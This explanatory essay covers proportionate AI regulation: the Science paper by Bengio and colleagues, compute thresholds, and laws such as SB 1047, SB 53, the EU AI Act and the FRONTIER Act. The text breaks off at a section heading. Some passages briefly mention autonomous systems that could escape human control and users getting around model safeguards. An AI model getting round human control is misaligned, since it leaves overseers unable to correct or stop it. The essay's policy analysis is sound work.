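# Proportionate AI oversight: strict rules for frontier systems, light ones for small models and academic research

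## What the Science paper proposed and why

Proportionate oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means matching the strictness of rules to the risk a system poses. In practice, the makers of a handful of very powerful systems usually face detailed regulation, while nearly all other developers have few duties or none. In May 2024, the journal *Science* published a case for this approach, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A shorter version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had appeared the previous October (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues are concerned about large-scale criminal or terrorist use of AI and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous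 systems.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations) in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The report is a scientific review that Bengio chairs. A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, which is close to the report's own definition. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are available for anyone to download, run and modify.

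### The proposal

The core of the proposal is two sentences in the section on governance. Bengio and colleagues want national institutions to spare "small, predictable AI models" from "undue bureaucratic hurdles", which would protect low-risk uses of AI and low-risk academic research. They say the most pressing scrutiny should fall on frontier systems, the few most powerful ones, which are trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and will have the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities.

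The sentence gives relief to a class of models. Academics benefit because the models they work with tend to fall into that class, but even a university laboratory would get no relief if it trained a frontier system. The word "undue" leaves room for some hurdles. The second "low-risk" was added after the preprint, which referred to protecting "low-risk use and academic research". That phrase could be read to cover all academic work, whatever its subject.

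Frontier developers would have to register key information about their systems and report incidents. Their staff would have whistleblower protection, and governments would monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would have deep access from the start of development, and could examine the model's inner workings and fine-tune it. Developers would also have to make a safety case, as is already done in aviation. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. The burden would be on the developer to show that a system is safe enough, not on the regulator to show that it is dangerous. Developers would also be liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

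A further tier above this one covers exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could get around human control. Governments should be ready to license the development of these systems, halt it when worrying capabilities appear, restrict the systems' roles in society, and require security that would keep out a hostile state's hackers. Until the laws are ready, companies should publish if-then commitments, meaning specific safety measures they will take if specific dangerous capabilities appear.

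### The argument behind it

Bengio and colleagues spend few words on why oversight should have this shape, which is normal for a paper of a few pages. Their case seems to rest on four premises:

1. The more capable a system is, the more hazardous and the less predictable it is.
2. The most capable systems are few and costly, so a regulator can identify them.
3. Strict oversight is expensive, and regulators' expertise is scarce.
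4. Small models of a familiar kind carry little extreme risk.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" states that the most powerful AI systems will have the most hazardous capabilities, and that these systems are few and trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. It does not state that a regulator can therefore find them, but that is a modest inference. The paper also says that oversight bodies need far more money and talent than current plans would give them, and that governments may not manage to build the necessary expertise quickly. It does not add that a regulator short of experts should assign them to a few systems, or that small, familiar models carry little extreme risk. It is fair to attribute this last premise to the paper, since the exemption for small models would be hard to defend without it, but it is still an inference.

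If hazard grows with capability, the most capable systems are easy to find and experts are scarce, then a regulator should look at the frontier first. Those premises don't show that it should leave everything else alone. The proposal's light rules for small models also depend on those models being safe, and later evidence has cast some doubt on that.

Bengio and colleagues cite two earlier works to support their sentence on frontier systems. One is about why such systems need their own rules, and the other is about what developers can and cannot predict.

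### Why the frontier needs its own rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates when researchers used it to find toxic molecules. The reasoning is that whoever builds a dangerous narrow model intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted law can deal with it.

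Most AI rules at the time covered the use of AI in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why that approach misses part of the danger from frontier models. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, because users keep finding ways around them and the developer may not know every harm to guard against. Third, capabilities spread, and rules for hospitals and police forces do nothing about a criminal with a copy of a model. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. After Meta released its LLaMA model to approved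 researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on public websites within a week.

The remedy is to regulate development and release as well as use. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that heavy rules would slow research on reliability and safety, which would make the original problem worse.

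An appendix to the white paper states the premise that the *Science* paper leaves implicit. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a blanket exemption for models trained with less than, say, 10^26 FLOP. They want to spare academics and small developers a heavy burden, since they expect these groups' models to add little to the total risk. As evidence, they cite a correlation across foundation models between more training compute and broader, deeper capabilities. A compute test is also simple and objective, a developer can apply it before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much compute (nearly $100 million or more at the time) can probably afford to comply.

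They also list the weaknesses. Some rules cover models that pose little risk, and some miss models that pose much. A fixed compute threshold tends to miss more risky models over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Somebody could also take an open-weight model just below the threshold and train it past that point. Anderljung and colleagues would consider light requirements on the release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which would narrow the exemption. Their scheme also depends on highly capable models staying expensive. If millions of people could build one, they write, policy might have to turn towards regulating use and defending against misuse.

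The best-known objection to the proposal also concerns money. Some developers and commentators warned in 2023 that licensing would favour large companies, which can bear the regulatory burden. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", since the burden would fall only on companies that develop the largest and most capable models. That answers the concern about small firms if the rules reliably separate them from large ones, but it does less for a company that wants to join the leaders. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a follow-up essay on the website Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) also expect the rules to affect only a handful of rich companies, but they concede that the market for the most advanced systems may become more concentrated. They would counter this with subsidies for smaller companies and with antitrust law.

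### What scale predicts

The other cited work, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), is by a team at the AI company Anthropic. The team calls it a paradox that a large model's particular abilities are not easy to forecast even though its overall performance is.

Developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts held-out data such as the next word of a text. Loss falls as developers scale up compute, data and model size together, and it follows a power law, roughly L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to results from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11 per cent if b were 0.05. This pattern holds over several orders of magnitude, and Ganguli and colleagues think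 it drives investment, because a company can work out in advance roughly what a bigger model will cost and how much better it will be on average.

Specific abilities are harder to predict than overall performance, and they can improve abruptly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing yields 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to forecast than conditions on a particular day.

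The researchers also tested a task that, unlike addition, could do harm. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such a model for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built for the purpose. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, against a ratio of 1.92 for COMPAS. Nobody had designed the model to predict reoffending, and both the ability and the bias came with scale.

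Some researchers raise the serious objection that sudden jumps in capability are only apparent, and result from all-or-nothing scoring. If a sum is marked only right or wrong, slow progress towards the right answer doesn't show until the end. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would have given the right forecast. That reply seems good enough for a regulator, who needs to know when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A smooth curve that people can draw only afterwards is little help with that. New capabilities were still unpredictable in early 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's Safety Report.

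This evidence directly supports the *Science* paper's claim about unpredictability. It supports the claim about hazard only by extension, since most of the jumps recorded by 2022 were in harmless skills. The support is weaker for small models. Ganguli and colleagues do find them easier to characterise than larger ones, but the small models in their charts are mostly smaller versions of the large ones, built by the same methods at about the same time. Their predictability may have as much to do with familiarity as with size, which is perhaps why Bengio and colleagues ask for both.

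In the same work, Ganguli and colleagues give a different reason to regulate universities lightly. The compute behind the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, and the academic share of such work fell sharply. They think academics are well placed to study safety but struggle to pay for it. They call for public or private experimental infrastructure to help academics and other outside scientists analyse large models. Exempting small models from rules would not make that analysis easier, and research on small models is a poor substitute because many surprising abilities appear only at scale.

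### Rules about models and rules about uses

The *Science* paper's principle differs from the risk-based regulation in the European Union's list of high-risk uses, where duties depend on what a system is for. COMPAS, for example, computes its score from 137 facts about a defendant, which makes it tiny by the standards of language models, and it poses no threat of mass casualties or loss of control. It would be a candidate for light treatment under the paper's principle but for strict treatment under a rule about uses, because a biased score can deprive somebody of their liberty.

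"Small" in this debate means unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a small model can still do plenty of ordinary harm. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, point out that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, and that rules covering only frontier systems would neglect these harms. One law can contain both kinds of rule, as the EU's AI Act does with its rules for high-risk uses and a separate category for the most powerful general-purpose models.

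### Two yardsticks for the frontier

Bengio and colleagues give no threshold in FLOP, dollars or any other unit. They do not say whether a model counts as small because of its parameters, its training compute or its cost, or whether research counts as academic because of who does it, who funds it or what it is for. These omissions are understandable in a short consensus paper, but a legislator has to settle each of these questions.

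A less obvious difficulty is that the paper uses two different standards. It calls for scrutiny of the few most powerful systems, which is a relative standard because it ranks systems against their contemporaries. Bengio and colleagues also ask for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, an absolute standard, and that relax if progress slows. The preprint also used both standards. Its main text referred to the most powerful systems, while a policy supplement defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could possess, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*.

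Rankings and capability milestones pick out the same systems as long as only the newest ones are dangerous. They give different results in two cases. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 was among the best language models but could not reliably count to ten, so a ranking would have triggered scrutiny that no sensible milestone would have. The opposite case, in which a system passes a dangerous milestone and still has the dangerous ability two years later when dozens of newer systems outrank it, is more worrying. It is pressing because open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A regulator who watches only the top of the ranking would stop tracking a capability at about the time that anyone can download it.

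Experts disagreed on which yardstick to use. Anderljung and colleagues based their definition on risk, but some of them would have preferred one based on exceeding existing capabilities, because a regulator could then tell whether the rules apply without first judging a model's dangers. Toner and Fist also favour the moving frontier, mainly because they want governments to start by gathering information, and least is known about the newest systems. This suggests that the two approaches could be combined, using rank to decide who must register and report, and milestones to decide who needs a licence or has to stop. Bengio and colleagues do not explicitly make this division, but their separate tier for exceptionally capable systems points towards it.

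A training-compute threshold, the central device in California's SB 1047 and several later laws, is an inexact measure of both a model's ability and how close it is to the frontier. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 FLOP as their example, which was probably more compute than anyone had used to train a model, so it marked the edge of the frontier. The largest training runs have since passed that number, so it no longer identifies the leading systems. It doesn't mark a fixed level of ability either, because algorithms improve. Anderljung and Korinek call compute a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and they expect the threshold to need adjusting. The white paper had suggested a formula that would lower it over time according to how well new models score on standard tests.

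## How laws define a frontier system: SB 1047 and its successors

A legislator who wants strict rules for a few AI systems has to pick them out before anyone knows how dangerous they will be. Bills have done this by the amount of compute used in training, the cost of that compute, the size of the developer, and what the model can do. Versions of California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener proposed in February 2024, used three of these measures over about seven months.

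### Counting operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A developer can work out beforehand which side of the line a model will fall on by using a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. When a model predicts a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and in those models only the active parameters count.

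Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

In Europe, this model is a regulated frontier system. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities as posing "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue. In California, the same model triggers no duties, even if its developer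 has billions in revenue.

The leading laboratories are above both lines, so the tenfold gap matters mostly to the companies behind them.

### SB 1047: cost replaces capability

SB 1047's early text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered models trained with less compute if they were expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, this second criterion was meant to account for algorithmic improvements. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model, even one above the compute threshold, if it determined that the model could not cause massive harm and sent its reasoning to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

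The final text dropped both provisions. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimates the cost using prices at the start of training, and the estimate has to be reasonable.

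Dropping the capability test made the bill much easier to apply. Under the early text, a start-up with a clever new method would have had to predict whether its cheap model would perform like an expensive one from 2024, and it might have guessed wrong. More companies would have faced this question as methods improved, because the standard was fixed at 2024 performance. Under the final text, anybody spending less than $100 million on a training run could ignore the bill. This made the bill under-inclusive, since it would have missed some high-risk models, such as a cheap model as capable as the largest ones of 2024. It was also somewhat over-inclusive, because it no longer had the limited duty exemption and covered any AI model that was big and expensive enough, including a narrow scientific one.

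As computing became cheaper, the cost floor would also have raised the threshold year after year, without anyone deciding to raise it. A price of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out at one dollar per 10^18. If computing costs more than that, the compute figure decides who is covered, and if it costs less, the cost floor does. At 50 cents per 10^18, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The bill also adjusted the dollar figure upwards for inflation.

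From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to reset the compute thresholds every year to match the models that posed a significant risk, but it could not change the cost floor. The agency could have exempted more developers by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it to 10^25 operations would have covered almost no additional models. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with that much compute costs only $10 million, which is below the floor.

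The bill set a separate test for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer with its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Reaching that computing threshold on a model with a trillion parameters would take about 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Below that level, the original developer had to take reasonable care over modified versions of its model, which the bill called derivatives. The definition of a derivative is oddly drafted. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs far less. The developer's testing procedure still had to address the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

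Before training began, the developer of a covered model had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut it down fully and promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it.

Before releasing or using the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harms on the scale of a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to infrastructure. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required a yearly compliance check by an independent auditor from 2026, an annual statement signed by a senior officer, and reports of safety incidents to the state's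 Attorney General within 72 hours. It protected whistleblowers, and it required companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model to identify their customers.

Most of this resembles the *Science* paper's list of duties for frontier systems, but the bill set a lighter burden of proof. It required reasonable care and did not require an official to approve models in advance. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30 per cent for later ones. For any covered model, these maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million.

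Bengio, Hinton and their co-author Stuart Russell signed a public letter supporting SB 1047 in August 2024, along with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than where people use them.

### The size of the developer

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the cost floor and applies only to foundation models. SB 1047's fine-tuning test applied only if the original model was itself covered, which left a gap that Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out for open-weight models just below the threshold. SB 53 deals with this gap by adding the compute from any later fine-tuning to that from the original training.

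In a larger change, SB 53 classifies companies as well as models. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Suppose a company trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on three times as many tokens, which would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. If its revenue were $200 million, it would have to publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and respect whistleblowers' rights. If its revenue were $600 million, it would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from its internal use of the model. Only large frontier developers can be fined under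 the law for breaking the reporting rules, by up to $1 million per violation.

As New York's legislature passed it in 2025, the RAISE Act had a $100 million cost floor like SB 1047's. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs to reproduce much of its ability, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and brought the law into line with California's. Removing the cost floor widens the law slightly, and the effect will grow as computing gets cheaper. The loss of the distillation provision probably matters more, since it was the only one aimed at small models with the abilities of large ones. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's law.

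Some writers would go further and apply frontier AI rules mainly on the basis of the developer's traits, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute, and less on the basis of its models or their uses (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One advantage is that a company can't stay under a yearly spending threshold by splitting its work among several models that each fall below a compute threshold. A company-level test also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as security and whistleblowing.

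A company's revenue measures its ability to pay for compliance, and perhaps how many customers its models reach, but a stolen or misused model is just as dangerous if its developer has little revenue. A revenue test therefore bases rules on what a company can afford, which departs from the *Science* paper's principle of matching rules to risk. The two approaches usually agree, since frontier training is expensive and the companies that do it tend to have large revenues. They can disagree when a company with little revenue trains a frontier model with investors' money.

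The federal bill with the most elaborate answer to this problem is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The text of 22 July 2026, which Trahan has since revised, has three tiers, all for developers of foundation models above 10^26 operations:

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. It must publish a report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
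- A large frontier developer has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a risk framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so.
- A very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. A licensed outside organisation must continually assess whether its safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months.

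The lowest tier has no revenue floor, so the bill still covers a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The fines, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, also apply to that tier, unlike California's. But both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion of investors' money and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it wouldn't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. If it kept its model to itself, it wouldn't have to produce the release report either, and its only reporting duty would be to disclose incidents. This seems a serious gap, since the bill otherwise addresses the risks of internal use.

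Replacing "and" with "or" would close this gap. Anthropic (2026) does this in the policy framework it published in June, which covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory with no revenue would be covered if it spent its $4 billion evenly over three years. A company that earned $300 million a year and spent $500 million would not be covered, although the FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier if its model was above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, also suggested a test based on either revenue or spending, with a lower revenue figure of about $100 million.

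| Law or proposal | Compute (FLOP) | Training cost | Developer's size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early text | 10^26 | – | – | Similar expected performance also counts |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 | Over $100 million | – | – |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | – | – | Developer can rebut the presumption |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | – | Over $500 million revenue for strictest duties | – |
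| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | – | Revenue and spending set the upper two tiers | – |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | – | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Possible later |

These thresholds will all go out of date, and the bills differ in who may change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. The bill would also require the department to take better algorithms into account, even though these are a reason to lower the thresholds.

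### Sacks's objection to 10^25

Anthropic turned its framework into a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Hashim argues that the bill is too weak, mainly because outside evaluators would need no licence and the government would struggle to block a dangerous model.

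David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft as too broad. It treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks wrote on X that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. The leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb than their richer rivals would.

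The arithmetic is right, and 10^25 FLOP is within reach of many start-ups. But the June framework also has a size test, which exempts a start-up that trains a model above that line until it earns $500 million a year from AI or spends $1 billion a year on research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Sacks has a strong point if the draft drops the size test. If the draft keeps it, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration, though some successful companies well behind the frontier would come under the rules as they grew.

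Sacks and Anthropic also differ on what the line is for. Sacks uses the relative yardstick, measuring the line against today's best models. Anthropic bases its thresholds on the resources it currently believes are needed to train a potentially dangerous model, which don't increase when someone else builds a bigger one. On this view, a line 100 times below the frontier could still be in the right place, or even too high. Sacks's comparison shows that the line no longer marks the frontier, but not that the models just above it are safe.

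### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would address the disputed question directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists. Several of SB 1047's duties began before training, when a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and the specific abilities that matter most are the hardest to forecast. A capability test is therefore better suited to duties that begin at release.

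The AI Act uses compute as an initial test and capability as the final one. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue to the Commission that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, as the *Science* paper proposed for frontier systems, and the Commission can reject the argument. SB 1047's limited duty exemption was similar, except that it let the developer make the determination itself.

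Anthropic also expects that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Such a threshold would have to cover models below the compute cutoff. The AI Act already allows this, since the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk based on factors such as its test results, training data and number of business users. Under SB 1047's early text, the developer of a smaller model would have had to work out whether the law applied. In Europe the Commission decides, but it can do so only if it knows about the model.

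## Whether small models can be presumed safe

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that such a law could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill would hold a large system to strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

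Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model. If such models exist, they should have rules too, but that hardly justifies having none for large models. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. But his complaint does apply to the weakest point of proportionate oversight, the presumption that small models are safe and so need only light rules.

### What "small" means

People call a model small if it has few parameters, took little compute to train, or comes from a small company. These properties often go together, but not always.

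A model's parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and therefore who can run it. Laws on frontier AI instead count training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *Open-weight models*, a summary of Epoch AI's research, recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much training data per parameter by August 2025. With that much data, a model of the same size would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold.

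A young company can also train a very large model. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. As the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs*, California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

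Bengio and colleagues asked for light treatment of models that are small and predictable, but if predictability comes largely from familiarity, size is a poor guide to it. A small model with a new architecture could be less predictable than a large one built to a well-studied recipe. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Experience with older models of the same size would be little help in predicting how such a model behaves. None of the compute thresholds in the frontier laws measures familiarity, so in effect these laws treat small models lightly whether or not they are predictable.

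### Compute as a first filter

Two months before the veto, Hooker (2024) made a fuller case against rules based on size in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker tracked the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on standard tests. Their average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B, for example, has 180 billion parameters but did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion.

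This is good evidence that a limit on parameters does not cap ability for long. It is weaker evidence against the laws, because Hooker sorted models by parameters and the laws use compute. Small models trained on a great deal of data may have improved partly because their training used more compute. The leaderboard also tested general knowledge and reasoning, and a good score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

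Hooker has other objections that do apply to compute. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has had safety training. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP. And no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They say that more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. But they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. In their view, it should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The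 US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

Compute is a suitable basis for a threshold because it is known in advance, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and a developer who cuts it will usually get a worse model. Capability tests and risk estimates are better indicators of danger, but they come later and cost more. Heim and Koessler's general rule is that cruder measures should trigger less costly duties. A compute threshold can justify requiring notification and testing, and perhaps a few precautions that the developer can drop if the tests go well.

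Later tests can release a harmless large model that the compute filter catches, but a dangerous small model that gets through faces no later tests. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with low compute could present significant risks, and they leave these partly to other laws, but they say models below the threshold are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. This was plausible in 2024, but whether it stays true depends on how fast abilities spread to cheaper models.

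### How a fixed line drifts

Bengio and colleagues put the yearly gain in the efficiency of training algorithms at 2.5-fold, a figure that comes from research on computer vision. If an ability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C / 2.5^t

If the compute needed for a given ability fell 2.5-fold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 after two and a half years and 6.4 × 10^24 after three, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, roughly 2.8-fold a year, the tenfold fall would take about 27 months.

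The price of a given ability falls faster than the computation it requires, because chips improve too. Bengio and colleagues put that improvement at 1.4-fold a year, which brings the total fall in price to 3.5-fold a year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices and without counting staff or experiments. After three years of prices falling 3.5-fold a year, the same ability would cost about $1.6 million. On these figures, many more developers could soon afford the ability while staying far below the compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that anyone who could afford to cross the threshold could afford to comply with the rules, but that argument doesn't cover these developers.

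The danger from models below the threshold does not necessarily grow 2.5-fold a year, because the rates are averages over general performance and particular hazardous skills may spread faster or slower. Heim and Koessler also treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a regulator would need to lower the threshold. Society may adapt in the meantime, and defenders may have had an ability for two years before it can be achieved with little compute.

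### Too many models above the line

The same fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI forecast the number of notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, very expensive, state of the art or historically important. It projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below that run roughly as they have been since 2010. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

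If investment levels off and only one or two companies stay at the top, Epoch forecasts about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If AI proves lucrative and investment spreads to many developers, the forecast rises to about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Epoch counted several products built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a similar forecast for the end of 2028, with a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 (range 103 to 306).

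The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch's forecast as a sign that the rules cover too many models, and calls the extra rules a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. But the forecast doesn't show that the models are harmless. A model that could help someone attack a power grid is no safer because 200 others could do the same. The counts do undermine the premise that few systems need scrutiny. A regulator with enough experts to examine ten models closely will struggle with 200, however dangerous they are.

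### Abilities below the line

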